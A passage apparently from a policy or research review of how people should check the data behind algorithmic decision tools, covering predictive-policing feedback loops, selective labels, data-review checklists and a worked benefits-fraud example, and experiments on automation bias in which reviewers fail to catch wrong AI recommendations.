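When both areas have the same crime rate, the final split of patrols between them depends on chance and on the initial number of balls. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every final split is equally likely. When the rates differ even slightly, the split becomes more extreme. With a crime rate of 10% in area A and 11% in area B, area A's share of patrols approaches zero, although dividing patrols in proportion to crime, the standard Ensign and colleagues use, would give it about 48%.

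They also ran the urn model with the Oakland data. For the two areas with the most recorded incidents, patrols in proportion to estimated drug crime would have gone to the busier area 56.7% of the time, but the simulation ended up sending every patrol there. Crimes that residents report weaken the feedback loop because they enter the data no matter where officers patrol. When resident reports and police discoveries had equal weight, the error was smaller but did not disappear, and the paper's formula gives the busier area about 60% of patrols.

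Someone checking the recommendations one at a time would have had trouble noticing this. Patrols did find crime in the recommended area, and the simulation produced no discoveries from the area officers did not visit.

The proposed correction discards discovered crimes in proportion to how often police visit an area. If 90% of patrols go to area A, the system discards 90% of the crimes they discover there and 10% of those discovered in area B. This cancels the effect of the extra visits. In the urn simulations, patrols then settled near the correct shares. Ensign and colleagues also applied the correction to PredPol in 300 simulated years, and its predictions fluctuated around the correct shares instead of varying widely between runs.

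These simulations cover two areas at a time, so they show how a loop can arise but not how large it would be in a real city. The correction also assumes that discovered and reported crimes reflect the true crime rates. If officers are quicker to record an offence in one area than in the other, adjusting for the number of visits will not remove the difference.

### Recovering the missing outcomes

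Without further assumptions, selective labels can leave the true rate almost completely unknown. In the fraud example, inspectors found eight frauds in group A, and the 800 people they did not inspect could all be honest or all be fraudulent. From the records alone, the fraud rate could be anywhere from 0.8% to 80.8% in group A and from 0.2% to 95.2% in group B.

*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) likewise gives only partial answers about an algorithm's performance when human decision-makers use information missing from the records. Its exact estimates require that selection be unrelated to the outcome among cases with the same recorded features, and that every kind of case have some chance of selection.

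A random check sample, such as DWP's sample of low-risk advances, satisfies both assumptions by design, because chance decides which cases staff examine. Staff must still reach the right answer about each case, and a small sample can be unrepresentative by chance. The method is also unsuitable for some decisions. A lender can approve a few risky applicants at random and absorb the losses, but a court could hardly release dangerous defendants at random.

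Courts may be able to learn from differences between judges instead. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2024), in *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, studied New York City bail cases from 2008 to 2013. Judges released 72% of defendants, and 30% of those released missed a court date or were rearrested. For defendants arrested at the same time and place, the court assigned judges almost at random, so lenient and strict judges saw similar people.

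Suppose judges who release 70% of defendants see misconduct from 26% of those they release, while judges who release 85% see it from 29%. Extending that trend to a judge who releases everyone gives 32%, an estimate of the misconduct rate if all defendants were released. Arnold and colleagues used a more flexible version of this calculation. It assumes that judges affect misconduct only through the decision to release and that the trend continues beyond the most lenient judges. No judge in the data released everyone, so the researchers could not observe that rate directly.

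Correcting for the missing outcomes reduced the mean squared error of the risk scores by about 12.5% but hardly changed the racial gap in scores. Software trained in the usual way gave Black defendants scores 2.5 percentage points higher than white defendants who were equally likely to miss court or be rearrested. The gap came from the information the software used. For example, Black defendants were more likely to have a past felony conviction than white defendants with the same likelihood of misconduct. Biased policing or prosecution in the past could explain that difference.

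Arnold and colleagues removed the gap by adjusting each piece of information for its link with race among people with the same likelihood of misconduct. After the adjustment, the error was still 12.1% lower than that of the usual software. The adjustment uses race explicitly, so it may conflict with US discrimination law. It also treats rearrest as an accurate measure of misconduct, although police decisions affect who gets arrested.

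Other methods infer the missing outcomes. A lender might assume that rejected applicants would have defaulted as often as approved applicants with the same recorded features. The assumption is reasonable if the two groups differ only because the lender changed its cut-off between their applications. It fails if loan officers rejected people who had just lost their jobs and did not record the reason. Blattner and Nelson instead used defaults on other debts, which are real outcomes, but this assumes that someone who misses credit card payments would also have missed mortgage payments.

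De-Arteaga and colleagues propose using the consistency of expert decisions to fill some of the gaps. If experts nearly always make the same decision about a certain kind of case, their agreement may be evidence about the unobserved outcome. The method depends on the experts agreeing because they are right, since a shared prejudice would also make them consistent.

An organisation can also deliberately choose some uncertain cases to learn from them. Employers usually see how well people perform only after hiring them, so software trained on past employees may keep recommending similar applicants. The economists Danielle Li, Lindsey Raymond and Peter Bergman have studied hiring software that raises the scores of applicants about whom it has less information.

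Suppose the software estimates that an applicant with a familiar background has a 60% chance of success, give or take 2 percentage points, and that one with an unusual background has a 55% chance, give or take 10. If it ranks applicants by the top of the range, the unusual applicant comes first, at 65% against 62%. As the employer hires more people with that background, the margin shrinks and the ranking depends more on how they perform. For this to work, the employer has to judge their performance fairly, and what it learns has to remain true for later applicants. Managers also have to accept some of these recommendations, or the software will never get the outcomes it was meant to learn from.

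## Which questions should reviewers ask about the data?

A recommendation to investigate a claimant looks the same whether the software learned from reliable records or badly distorted ones. To tell the difference, someone has to ask how the records were made. Researchers and governments have published sets of questions that help with this, but for different people at different stages of a project. None of the six sets below covers everything a reviewer of algorithmic recommendations needs, although together they supply most of the questions for a short working list.

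### Questions for judging a proposal

The oldest of the six, *Before You Make That Big Decision* (Kahneman, Lovallo and Sibony, 2011), deals with recommendations that people make. It lists 12 questions for executives who must accept or reject a proposal from their staff, such as an acquisition or a price cut. Its premise is that people cannot see the biases in their own thinking but can see them in other people's, so the reviewer has to be independent of the team that made the proposal.

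Executives consider three of the questions privately: whether the team stands to gain, whether it has fallen in love with its idea, and whether anyone on it disagreed. They ask the team another six, about misleading analogies, alternatives, missing information, where the numbers came from, the assumption that someone successful in one area will succeed in another, and attachment to past decisions. The remaining three are whether the forecast is too optimistic, whether the worst case is bad enough, and whether the team is too cautious.

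Some of these questions transfer well to software. To find missing information, the executive imagines making the same decision again in a year, asks what information would be useful then, and tries to get it now. In one of the article's examples, a chief executive finds an acquisition convincing until he realises he has seen no legal review of the target company's patents. To check the numbers, the executive asks which are facts, which are estimates and who proposed the first figure.

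The checklist covers how a team reasons, so it has no questions about sampling or how outcomes were recorded. It suits the decision to buy a scoring system or renew its contract, where the supplier is the team making the proposal. Kahneman and colleagues did not design it for routine decisions, and an officer with 40 flagged claims a day could not question a team about each one.

### Questions for describing a dataset

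*Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2020) proposed that every dataset come with a document like the data sheets that accompany electronic components. The dataset's creators answer questions about why they made it, what it contains, how they collected, cleaned and labelled it, and which uses suit it. From the answers, a reader can learn whether the dataset includes every case or only a sample, how the creators chose the sample, what period it covers and which information is missing. Most of the questions need more than a yes or no. Creators should read them before collecting any data, while they can still change their plans.

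A dataset's own creators write its datasheet. Gebru and colleagues state that a datasheet does not verify the dataset's contents or demonstrate construct validity (that a measure captures what it is supposed to capture). The datasheet question about missing information also excludes anything the creators removed on purpose, which may be what a reviewer needs to know.

Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard, who distinguished the three meanings of "representative", suggest adding a few questions to such documents. What is the purpose of the data, and which population should they describe? Which meaning of "representative" did the creators aim for, and how did they draw the sample? Is the sample good enough for the purpose? These questions are meant to replace unsupported claims of representativeness. In a survey of papers that introduced datasets at two 2021 conferences, about 9% at one and 6% at the other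 claimed representativeness without giving a scientific reason. The added questions cover which cases are in the data, but not whether the recorded outcomes are right.

### Questions for deciding whether to use a system

*A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston, Kawakami and colleagues, 2022) sketches a protocol, mainly about outcomes, for people considering a predictive system. Those people first describe the decision that staff have to make and what it is meant to achieve. Then they imagine an oracle that can answer any question about the future, write down what they would ask it, and compare that with the outcomes they have data on.

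At a child-welfare hotline, for example, staff decide which reports to investigate. Ideally, they would know whether the child will suffer harm or neglect in the next year. The data contain two substitutes for that outcome. One is whether someone reports the child again, which the agency records for every child. But people are more likely to report poor families and families of colour, whatever the true risk. The other is whether the agency later removes the child from home, which has the same selective-labels problem as foster-care placement.

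The protocol also covers whether the decision changes the outcome. An investigation may lead to help that keeps a child safe. The records would then make that family look low-risk, and software trained on them could advise staff to ignore similar families who need that help. Other questions are about whether the people in the training data resemble those on whom staff will use the system. In the example, the data run from 2015 to 2020, but in 2019 a new rule required teachers and sports coaches to report suspected abuse, so later calls may differ from most of those in the data. Coston and colleagues describe the questions as a skeleton and stress that good answers are not enough to justify using a system.

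*The Situate AI Guidebook* (Kawakami, Coston and colleagues, 2024) has a broader scope. It contains 132 questions to discuss before an agency commits to a tool, developed over eight months with 32 people from four US public agencies and three community groups. Of these, 52 concern goals and intended use, 38 society and law, 24 governance, and only 18 data and modelling. One of the data questions is whether a term's meaning has changed. In child-welfare records, for example, "reunification" may not always have meant returning a child to a parent.

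Asking early matters because agencies often discover problems late. Michigan's unemployment agency used a fraud-detection system for more than two years before it realised that over 90% of the system's fraud flags were false. One participant in the guidebook project described a team whose leaders had requested a model to help choose whom to investigate for fraud. The team tried to talk them out of it because the model would have flagged many innocent people for an intrusive investigation. The guidebook helps teams make such arguments, but it offers little to an officer who must decide a flagged claim today.

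The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* is a compulsory questionnaire for federal departments that automate all or part of an administrative decision. The current version has 65 questions about risk and 41 about measures to reduce it. Departments complete the questionnaire at the start of design and again before launch, and the score determines which safeguards they need.

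The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) gives the wording of the current questions. Departments must state whether the training data represent their clients and how they checked, who collected the data, and whether anyone decided to exclude some of it. They also assess the harm to people whom the system wrongly includes or overlooks, and report whether they log overrides. No question directly addresses what the recorded outcome measures or whose outcomes are missing.

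The scoring can also hide a serious problem with the data, because one very bad answer may make little difference to the total. The risk questions carry up to 169 points, of which the 16 data questions account for at most 55, or about 3.4 each on average. Points for reducing risk can also lower a project's impact level. A project with 90 risk points scores 53%, which counts as high impact, but if the department earns at least 60 of the 75 points for reducing risk, the score falls by 15% to 76.5 points, or 45%, which counts as moderate. Departments that do not know an answer must choose the option with the lowest score, so ignorance of a risk can make a project look safer. On the questions about representativeness and bias, however, they can answer "unsure" and explain why.

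More recent guides also focus on whether to adopt a system. *To AI or Not to AI* (2025), by the US non-profit CDT, advises public agencies to start with a problem, consider whether AI is a viable solution, and then compare it with the alternatives. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency piloted an assessment tool in late 2024, and the country's AI policy now requires impact assessments.

### A working list of nine questions

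A list for reviewers can be much shorter than these sets because it covers only the data. Coston and colleagues warn that checklists of steps to complete before release can encourage teams to assume that release will follow, so each question below comes with an answer that should stop or limit use. "We don't know" should also limit use, at least until someone finds out.

The questions about excluded data come from several sources. The question of who is absent comes from the datasheets, the representativity questions and the Canadian tool. The question of what someone removed comes mainly from the Canadian tool and covers the deliberate removals that the datasheet question leaves out. The question of what the reviewer can add adapts the missing-information question from Kahneman and colleagues to a single case. The Canadian tool has a related question about whether the system uses all the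 information a client provided.

The datasheets and the representativity questions both cover how cases entered the records. The question about unseen outcomes comes from the validity protocol. Four of the sets deal with time. The datasheets cover the period of collection, the protocol covers differences between past and future cases, the guidebook covers changed definitions, and the Canadian tool covers outdated data.

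The questions about historical patterns draw less directly on their sources. Kahneman and colleagues ask who supplied the first number and whether a team is too attached to past decisions. The datasheets include a description of the labels, which are the outcomes that the software learns to predict. The question about whose decisions those labels record combines these two sources. The question about what the outcome measures restates the oracle question in plainer words. The last question, about the system's effect on its own data, extends the protocol's question about whether decisions change outcomes. The Canadian tool also covers whether a system keeps learning while in use, but not whether its recommendations determine which new examples it learns from.

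| Question | Evidence that would answer it | Answer that should stop or limit use | Who can answer | When to ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Excluded data* | | | | |
| Who is absent or rare in the data? | Records and error rates for each group, beside its share of current cases | A group has few records and no separate test: do not use the system on that group | Supplier and data team | Once per system; then check whether this person belongs to such a group |
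| Which facts or records did someone remove, and why? | A list of removals with reasons | A removed fact often changes the right decision: reviewers check it by hand, or use stops | Supplier | Once per system; then check whether the fact matters here |
| What relevant fact can the reviewer add? | The file, documents and the person's own account | A reliable new fact explains the recommendation: do not act on it | Case reviewer | Once per case |
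| *Sampling* | | | | |
| How did cases enter the records? | The selection rules, and the number of cases chosen under each | Staff suspicion selected every case, or nobody knows: do not rely on the reported accuracy | Data team | Once per system |
| Whose outcomes did nobody see? | A count of cases without outcomes, and a random check sample | Developers recorded unseen outcomes as "no fraud": stop until they correct this | Supplier and data team | Once per system |
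| When did the organisation collect the data, and what has changed since? | Start and end dates, and later changes in rules, forms and claimants | A change affects facts the system relies on: stop or add a manual check for those cases | Supplier for the dates, data team for the changes | Once per system; then check whether the change affects this case |
| *Historical patterns* | | | | |
| Whose past decisions are the labels? | Instructions to the staff who recorded them, appeal results and repeat checks | Labels record suspicion, or other staff often disagree with them: stop until someone checks them | Data team, with experienced reviewers | Once per system |
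| What does the recorded outcome measure? | Its exact definition, beside the event the organisation cares about | It includes much that is not that event: allow only milder action | Supplier and data team | Once per system |
| Has the system shaped its own data? | Retraining dates, and the share of new records that its recommendations selected | New versions learn only from cases it selected: add random cases before retraining | Supplier and data team | Once per system, and at each retraining |

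The people who review cases often cannot answer these questions themselves. *Towards Regulatable AI Systems* (Shen, Tao and colleagues, 2023) examines which requirements in two government checklists experts could verify, including those in the Canadian directive that the assessment tool supports. If a dataset records group membership, experts can measure how unevenly it represents different groups. They can also measure how often the people who labelled it agreed with one another. But an analyst who looks only at the data may not notice that healthcare costs are a poor measure of illness. Noticing this takes knowledge of how patients get care, so the data team and experienced staff should answer the questions about labels and outcomes together.

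### Once per system or once per case

Eight of the nine questions have answers that apply to every case, so an organisation should answer them before launch and revisit them when the software, the data or the rules change. The Government of Canada likewise requires departments to review their assessments on a schedule and whenever a system's functions or scope change.

Asking every question about every claim would be impractical. If each question took three minutes, an officer with 40 claims a day would need 18 hours to answer them all. The officer would also have to guess most of the answers, because a claim file does not show how the supplier chose its training records.

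Only the question about what the reviewer can add needs a full answer for every case. Three of the system-wide answers also need a quick check, to see whether a missing group, a removed fact or a later rule change affects the person concerned. To do this, reviewers need the system-wide answers in front of them. One page could list the groups on which staff must not use the system, the facts it lacks, recent changes that affect it, and what its score predicts.

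### One recommendation from start to finish

In this invented example, a benefits agency buys software that recommends fraud investigations. Before the review described here, the agency suspended payments as soon as an investigation began. In June 2026, the software recommends investigating Anna, a cleaner. She declared wages of £800 for April and £800 for May, but her employer reported nothing for April and £1,600 for May.

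The agency's data team has already worked through the questions about the system. The supplier trained it on 30,000 past investigations, only 150 of which involved self-employed people, although they make up 12% of current claimants. Because there were so few records and no separate test, the agency does not use the system on self-employed people. Anna is an employee, so this limit does not affect her.

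The data team asked what the supplier had removed and learned that the software does not use the dates on which people earned their wages, because employers recorded them in different formats. The system compares monthly totals one month at a time, so it cannot distinguish wages earned in May from April wages that an employer reported late. Officers have to check the dates themselves whenever a recommendation depends on a single month's pay, as Anna's does.

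The answers about sampling are a reason to give the recommendation less weight. Staff had opened all 30,000 investigations because something looked wrong. The supplier's sales material said that 70% of the past cases the system would have flagged involved an overpayment. Nobody had seen the outcomes of claims that staff did not investigate, though the supplier had at least not counted those claims as honest. To learn about ordinary claims, the agency examined a random sample of 3,000. The system flagged 150 of them, of which 60 (40%) involved an overpayment and 30 (20%) involved fraud, so on this evidence four in five people it flags have not committed fraud.

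The training records cover 2021 to 2023. In 2025, the agency gave employers an extra month to report wages, so late reports are now more common than in the training data. A sudden jump in reported pay is therefore weaker evidence against Anna than it would have been in 2023.

The labels came from investigators' findings. The data team found 500 cases that the training data still counted as overpayments although a tribunal had reversed the finding, and the supplier corrected those labels and retrained the model before launch. Other mistaken findings may remain, because not everyone appeals. The team also asked what the model was trained to predict, which was any overpayment above £100, including those caused by claimants' honest mistakes or errors by the agency's own staff. A high score therefore means that an overpayment is more likely, not that the claimant has been dishonest. The agency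 decided that a recommendation could justify checking a claim but not suspending payment.

The supplier has not retrained the system since launch, so its recommendations have not yet affected its training data. Under the agency's current plans, four-fifths of the new training records for the next version would be selected using those recommendations. The agency will include the random check sample in that version's training data and use the sample's results to correct for how staff selected the other cases. This does not change how the officer should treat Anna's claim.

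The officer now has to ask what the file can add to the score. Anna declared £1,600 over two months and her employer reported the same total, which fits a late report of her April wages. The officer knows from the one-page summary that the system compares single months, so the score doesn't already include the matching totals. But the totals would also match if Anna had earned nothing in April and £1,600 in May, and then her May payment might have been too high.

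If the officer had to decide this again in a year, they would want the two payslips, which Anna can probably send within days. Asking for them is also much milder than opening an investigation. The officer therefore decides to seek more information, leaves Anna's payments running and does not open an investigation. If the payslips show that she earned £800 in each month, the officer will refuse the recommendation and log the late report as the reason. If they show that she earned the whole £1,600 in May, the officer will accept the recommendation and investigate why her declaration was wrong.

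## Does asking about the data help people notice problems?

Questions about data can prevent harm only if people notice faults they would otherwise miss and then get answers good enough to act on. Researchers have mostly studied whether people notice such faults, using short experiments.

### Engineers with and without a datasheet

Boyd (2020), in *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, tested whether datasheets help engineers notice ethical problems in a dataset. She gave 23 people who worked with or studied machine learning a task from a fictional chain of jewellery shops. The chain wanted software to detect faces on its security cameras, and later to recognise repeat offenders and suspicious behaviour. Everyone received the same 171 photographs, of which about 71% appeared to show men and 89% white people.

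Boyd randomly chose 11 participants to receive a datasheet as well. It stated that the photographs came from a website with mostly white and male users, and that the people in them had not necessarily consented. Participants spent about 25 minutes planning their approach while thinking aloud. Boyd then interviewed them, starting with neutral questions about their plans and ending with a direct question about ethical or legal issues.

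| When the participant first mentioned an ethical problem | With datasheet | Without datasheet |
|---|---|---|
| Unprompted, while working | 7 | 4 |
| In the interview, before the direct question | 1 | 3 |
| In answer to the direct question | 2 | 5 |
| Never | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 11 | 12 |

In the datasheet group, 64% raised a problem unprompted, against 33% of the others. But the groups were so small that, if the datasheet had no effect, random assignment would still produce a gap at least this large in its favour about 15% of the time. Only four of the seven people in the datasheet group who raised a problem had the datasheet on screen when they first did so. The gap was also smaller for the skewed photographs, which five people with a datasheet and four without mentioned unprompted. The sessions took place in July 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, and Boyd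 thought race and policing might have been on people's minds more than usual.

Of the 12 people without a datasheet, eight raised no problem while working, but all eight named one when Boyd questioned them in interviews. Some did so when she asked only what the model would be useful for or what other data they wanted. The one person who never mentioned a problem had a datasheet but did not open it. This suggests that a colleague's questions may help people notice problems much as a datasheet does, and are harder to ignore. However, every participant received flawed materials, so the study can't show how often the same questions would lead people to object to sound data.

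A datasheet can also reassure people too much. One engineer took its existence as a sign that others had probably discussed the concerns already, but still read it critically.

### Skewed photographs that most people accepted

Boyd's datasheet described the imbalance in words. In *Racial Bias in AI Training Data* (2025), Cheng Chen, Eunchae Jang and S. Shyam Sundar tested whether people without technical training would notice such an imbalance themselves. Their three online experiments, with 769 participants in total, used a prototype that classified facial expressions. Participants saw examples of the faces used to train it and said whether they thought the system treated every racial group equally.

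Penn State's *Most users cannot identify AI bias, even in training data* describes three experiments with happy and sad faces. In all three, most people reported no bias. In the first experiment, the happy faces were mostly white and the sad faces mostly Black. In the second, some participants saw only white faces, both happy and sad. The third used these arrangements, their opposites and a balanced set, and recruited equal numbers of Black and white participants.

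Black participants were more likely than white participants to report the problem, but often only when Black people's faces represented unhappiness. Perhaps people are quicker to notice an unflattering pattern when it concerns their own group. A review team with varied backgrounds might therefore catch some problems that a uniform team would miss, but these results give little reason to expect it to notice when a group is missing from the data.

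Participants responded much more to the system's mistakes than to the make-up of its training data. When it classified white people's expressions well and Black people's badly, they judged it biased and paid little attention to the training faces. This is a reason to show reviewers error rates for each group alongside the make-up of the data. Showing error rates does not help when the system predicts a badly chosen outcome, such as healthcare costs instead of illness.

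The researchers' question may make people look less observant than they were. Someone could notice that all the sad faces were Black but not realise that software would learn to link the two, and so answer that the system treated everyone equally. The problem would go unreported, just as it would if they had missed the pattern, but they would need an explanation of how training works rather than someone to point the pattern out.

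### Cases unlike the training data

A reviewer who knows about a gap in the data still has to recognise the cases that fall into it. *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations* (Liu, Lai and Tan, 2021) describes experiments with three models, each trained on data with a deliberate gap. The first predicted whether defendants would break the terms of their pretrial release, and was trained only on defendants aged 25 or over. The second predicted reoffending in the COMPAS data, and was trained only on defendants aged 26 or over. The third predicted people's professions from online biographies, and was trained only on the longer ones. For each task, 1,296 online participants judged ten cases like the training data and ten unlike it.

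The gap made the pretrial model much less accurate for defendants under 25. In one comparison, its accuracy was 68% for older defendants and 55% for those under 25, where guessing would give 50%. Unaided participants were 61% accurate for older defendants and 56% accurate for younger ones.

The results of the pretrial task do not clearly show that participants noticed that young defendants were missing from the training data. Participants' decisions matched the model's wrong predictions less often for young defendants than for older ones. But the same was true of participants who never saw the predictions, so at least some of the difference came from how people judge young defendants, not from suspicion of the model. In most conditions, participants also agreed less with the model's correct predictions about young defendants. Participants who saw the predictions matched more of the wrong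 ones than those who did not, even for young defendants.

In the biography task, however, participants who saw the model's predictions agreed with wrong ones about as often when the biography was short as when it was long. People working with the model did not significantly outperform the model alone in any of the three tasks, whether or not the case resembled the training data.

Liu, Lai and Tan also let some participants question the model in a limited way. They could change details such as a defendant's age or number of past arrests and see whether the prediction changed. In the two tasks about defendants, people with this tool were more likely to call the assistance useful, but they were no better at rejecting wrong predictions. In the COMPAS task, people with the tool more often named race and sex among the facts that had most influenced them.

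These were simple models, but the more recent experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* fits the same pattern. Adding explanations and separate advice for each type of data made participants more inclined to agree with the AI, but no better at spotting its mistakes.

Software can try to detect unusual cases and warn people about them, so that people don't have to spot them unaided. *Reliable and Trustworthy Machine Learning for Health Using Dataset Shift Detection* (2021) reports an online study of a confidence score that reflected how closely a health case matched the training data. Participants trusted predictions less when the scores were low, and were less willing to base medical decisions on them. That is the intended reaction, but its value depends on whether the score is right and on what people do next, since a patient with an unusual scan still needs a diagnosis.

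People may also react too little to an unusual case. In *Warnings and Endorsements*, DosSantos DiSorbo, Ferreira and colleagues propose that people adjust AI predictions by amounts that are too similar in familiar and unfamiliar cases. Suppose a model's estimates are typically £5 too low for familiar cases and £50 too low for unfamiliar ones. A reviewer who adds £20 to every estimate makes the familiar ones worse and leaves the unfamiliar ones £30 too low.

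### Reminders about facts the system lacks

The working list includes one question to ask in every case: what relevant fact can the reviewer add? In *Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables*, Holstein, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2022) tested whether a reminder helps people use such facts. They asked 664 people in the US to predict house prices with a model's help. Participants saw eight facts about each house, but the researchers withheld three of them from the model: the quality of the materials, the number of full bathrooms and the type of heating.

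One group got no reminder. Another was told at the start which three facts the model lacked. A third got the same message at the start and again with every house, with those facts highlighted. Everyone practised on 12 houses, seeing the true price after each prediction, and then predicted the prices of 12 more without feedback.

| Reminder | Average improvement on the model's error |
|---|---|
| None | $17,466 |
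| At the start only | $15,560 |
| At the start and with every house | $20,226 |

All three groups did better than the model, but neither kind of reminder produced a significant improvement over no reminder. Participants with more experience of browsing houses for sale had tended to disregard the model, and the repeated reminder led them to combine its estimate with the missing facts. Among less experienced participants, the single early reminder increased errors. Holstein and colleagues suggest that it made them aware of a gap without helping them adjust for it.

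The house-price experiment left little room for a reminder to help. Participants had only eight facts to read and saw the true price after each practice house, so most worked out what mattered for themselves. A child-welfare worker may have a long file and wait months to learn the outcome, if they ever do. Reminders could be more useful there, but this experiment can't show whether they are.

The study shows that a list of missing facts needs to indicate how important each one is. Adding material quality to the model would have raised its accuracy by 6.2 percentage points. Adding heating type would have raised it by only 0.8, because the other facts already contained most of the same information. The reminder highlighted both in the same way. During practice, less experienced people who got a reminder tried to use the heating type and seem to have stopped only after feedback showed that it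 did not help, so a reviewer without feedback might keep using it.

### What suppliers leave out

All these experiments gave participants the relevant information, but public agencies often have to get it from the company that sells the system. In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when agencies ask. The GovAI Coalition, a group of mostly US state and local governments, publishes an AI FactSheet with 23 open-ended questions for suppliers. More than 300 public organisations use it. The researchers examined 39 completed sheets and interviewed nine people from suppliers and ten from public agencies.

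Two researchers scored the sheets from 1 to 3 for how much they disclosed. Suppliers scored best on explaining what their product was for, with 16 of the 39 sheets receiving the top score. But 22 sheets received the lowest score on training data. In these, suppliers typically wrote that they had collected the data with "proprietary methods" or trained the system on "tens of thousands of images". Another ten sheets named the type of data, such as past permit files from local governments, but usually not which places or people it covered. The remaining seven gave a substantial answer.

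Answers about performance were no better. Twenty-one of the sheets contained no results, although 18 of those mentioned some way of measuring performance. Suppliers that gave a figure often described the test data only as internal or proprietary. One reported "90% response accuracy based on internal testing". An agency cannot tell from that figure how the system would perform on the agency's cases or whose cases it would get wrong.

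Suppliers had several reasons for saying little. The coalition publishes many completed sheets in a searchable register, so companies treated them as advertising. Some feared that competitors would obtain their methods through public records requests. Others could not answer because they had built their products on another company's model and did not know what data had trained it. A promise of confidentiality might persuade companies to share what they are withholding, but it would not help those that lack the information.

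One supplier answered the question about bias by saying it managed bias through "a mandatory human review process". An agency relying on this answer learns nothing about the data, and its reviewers may be expected to catch a bias that nobody has described to them.

Kuehnert and colleagues think agencies can still use the sheets to start a conversation. An agency can ask what the human review consists of, or which local governments supplied the permit files. The researchers recommend adding independent audits, pilots and testing, and advise against certifying products based on the sheets alone. Checking a random sample can make up for some missing answers, but it can't show how staff chose the original cases or what instructions they followed when recording the outcomes.

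The scores measure how much suppliers disclosed, not whether it was true. The sheets covered many kinds of AI, including chatbots, and came from companies that had chosen to take part. A buyer who makes full answers a condition of the contract might get more disclosure.

### From noticing a problem to preventing harm

Getting people to complete a form is easier than getting them to use it well, as surgical checklists illustrate. Alex Haynes and colleagues (2009) studied eight hospitals in eight countries that introduced a safety checklist, with local teams training staff to use it. Deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8% of patients, and complications from 11% to 7%. Ontario later required its hospitals to report publicly on their use of surgical checklists. David Urbach and colleagues (2014) compared the three months before adoption with the three months after at 101 of those hospitals and found no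 significant improvement. Deaths went from 0.71% to 0.65%, and complications from 3.86% to 3.82%, although hospitals reported using the checklists in nearly all operations.

Both studies were before-and-after comparisons, and the hospitals differed in many ways, so the contrast does not prove that training caused the different results. But it shows that high reported use is poor evidence of benefit. An agency could likewise file answers to all nine questions for every system it buys without changing how it uses those systems.

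People who notice the same problem may also disagree about what to do. In Boyd's study, one engineer worried that a false match could bring armed police into a shop and put someone's life at risk over a stolen ring. Another, in the datasheet group, preferred a system that made more false matches because missing a thief would cost the shop more. Better documentation would not have settled that disagreement. Someone in the organisation has to decide which errors are worse and have the authority to limit or stop the system.

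Losses at each step compound quickly. Suppose reviewers notice 60% of serious data faults, get a usable answer about half of those, and persuade the organisation to act on half of the faults they can then explain. Only 15% of serious faults would lead to any change, and some of those changes would not work.

None of these studies compared a full structured data review with ordinary review and counted the harmful decisions that each prevented. A trial could do this by randomly assigning agencies or teams to one kind of review before they adopt a system, then counting wrong decisions about people in random samples from the following months. It would need to include some systems with sound data and some with flawed data, to show how often reviewers block systems that help.

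## Do reviewers catch wrong recommendations in experiments?

A reviewer who knows all about a system's data still has to judge whether a given recommendation is wrong. Researchers can measure how well people do this by planting wrong recommendations in cases where they know the right answer. Reviewers in these experiments usually catch some of the planted errors, but the errors also lead them into mistakes they would not have made without the system's advice.

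### Heart sounds and a failing system

Schlicker and colleagues asked 48 people to classify recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with advice from an AI system. They call all the participants physicians, although 18 were final-year medical students. The researchers told participants that the system had been 96% accurate in earlier tests, but had edited its recommendations by hand.

Each participant heard four blocks of ten recordings. The recommendations were right for nine recordings in the first block, six in the second, five in the third and none in the fourth. Every recording came with a visual trace. In the last block, the researchers used a trace from a different recording as an extra sign that something had gone badly wrong.

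Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the first block, one recommendation in ten was wrong, so accepting every recommendation would have scored 90%. To score 81%, participants must have rejected between 10% and 21% of the correct recommendations, depending on how often they caught the wrong ones. In the last block, every recommendation was wrong and there were only two possible answers, so participants caught 58% of the wrong recommendations.

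In the last three of the four blocks, the physicians undid only part of the harm that the recommendations caused. They did better than the system, but worse than they would have done unaided. A system that is always wrong is easy to beat, since anyone who disagrees with it even once will do better. The evidence that the recommendations did harm comes from the half of the physicians who classified each recording before they saw the recommendation. The accuracy of their first answers did not change significantly over the four blocks, but their final answers got worse as the system did.

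Only six of the 48 participants (12.5%) mentioned the system's decline unprompted, and 18 (37.5%) reported it when the researchers asked about changes. Failing to notice the decline may matter as much as missing individual errors, because someone who misjudges single cases but notices the decline can still report the system or stop using it.

The blocks always came in the same order, so tiredness may have contributed to the decline. Schlicker and colleagues also cannot fully separate the effects of the wrong recommendations in the last block from those of the mismatched traces. But the participants who judged before seeing the recommendations saw the same traces, and their unaided accuracy stayed fairly steady. This suggests that the wrong recommendations caused most of the decline.

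### Wrong advice in other medical tasks

Earlier work had found even lower catch rates. In 2023, Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating of how suspicious it looked. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, summarises the results. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%. Also in 2023, Jabbour and colleagues showed clinicians systematically biased AI predictions about patients' diagnoses. The predictions lowered the clinicians' accuracy, and explaining them did not restore it.

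Software can also mislead reviewers by flagging nothing. Sánchez describes a 2026 study in which ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service examined the same cases with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers the AI missed, the readers typically found 71% without the prompts and 39% with them.

Training people to use AI may not be enough for them to catch its wrong recommendations. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues report a 2025 trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course that included critical evaluation of AI output. Each physician diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. These physicians scored 73% for diagnostic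 reasoning, against 85% for the others, a gap of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment.

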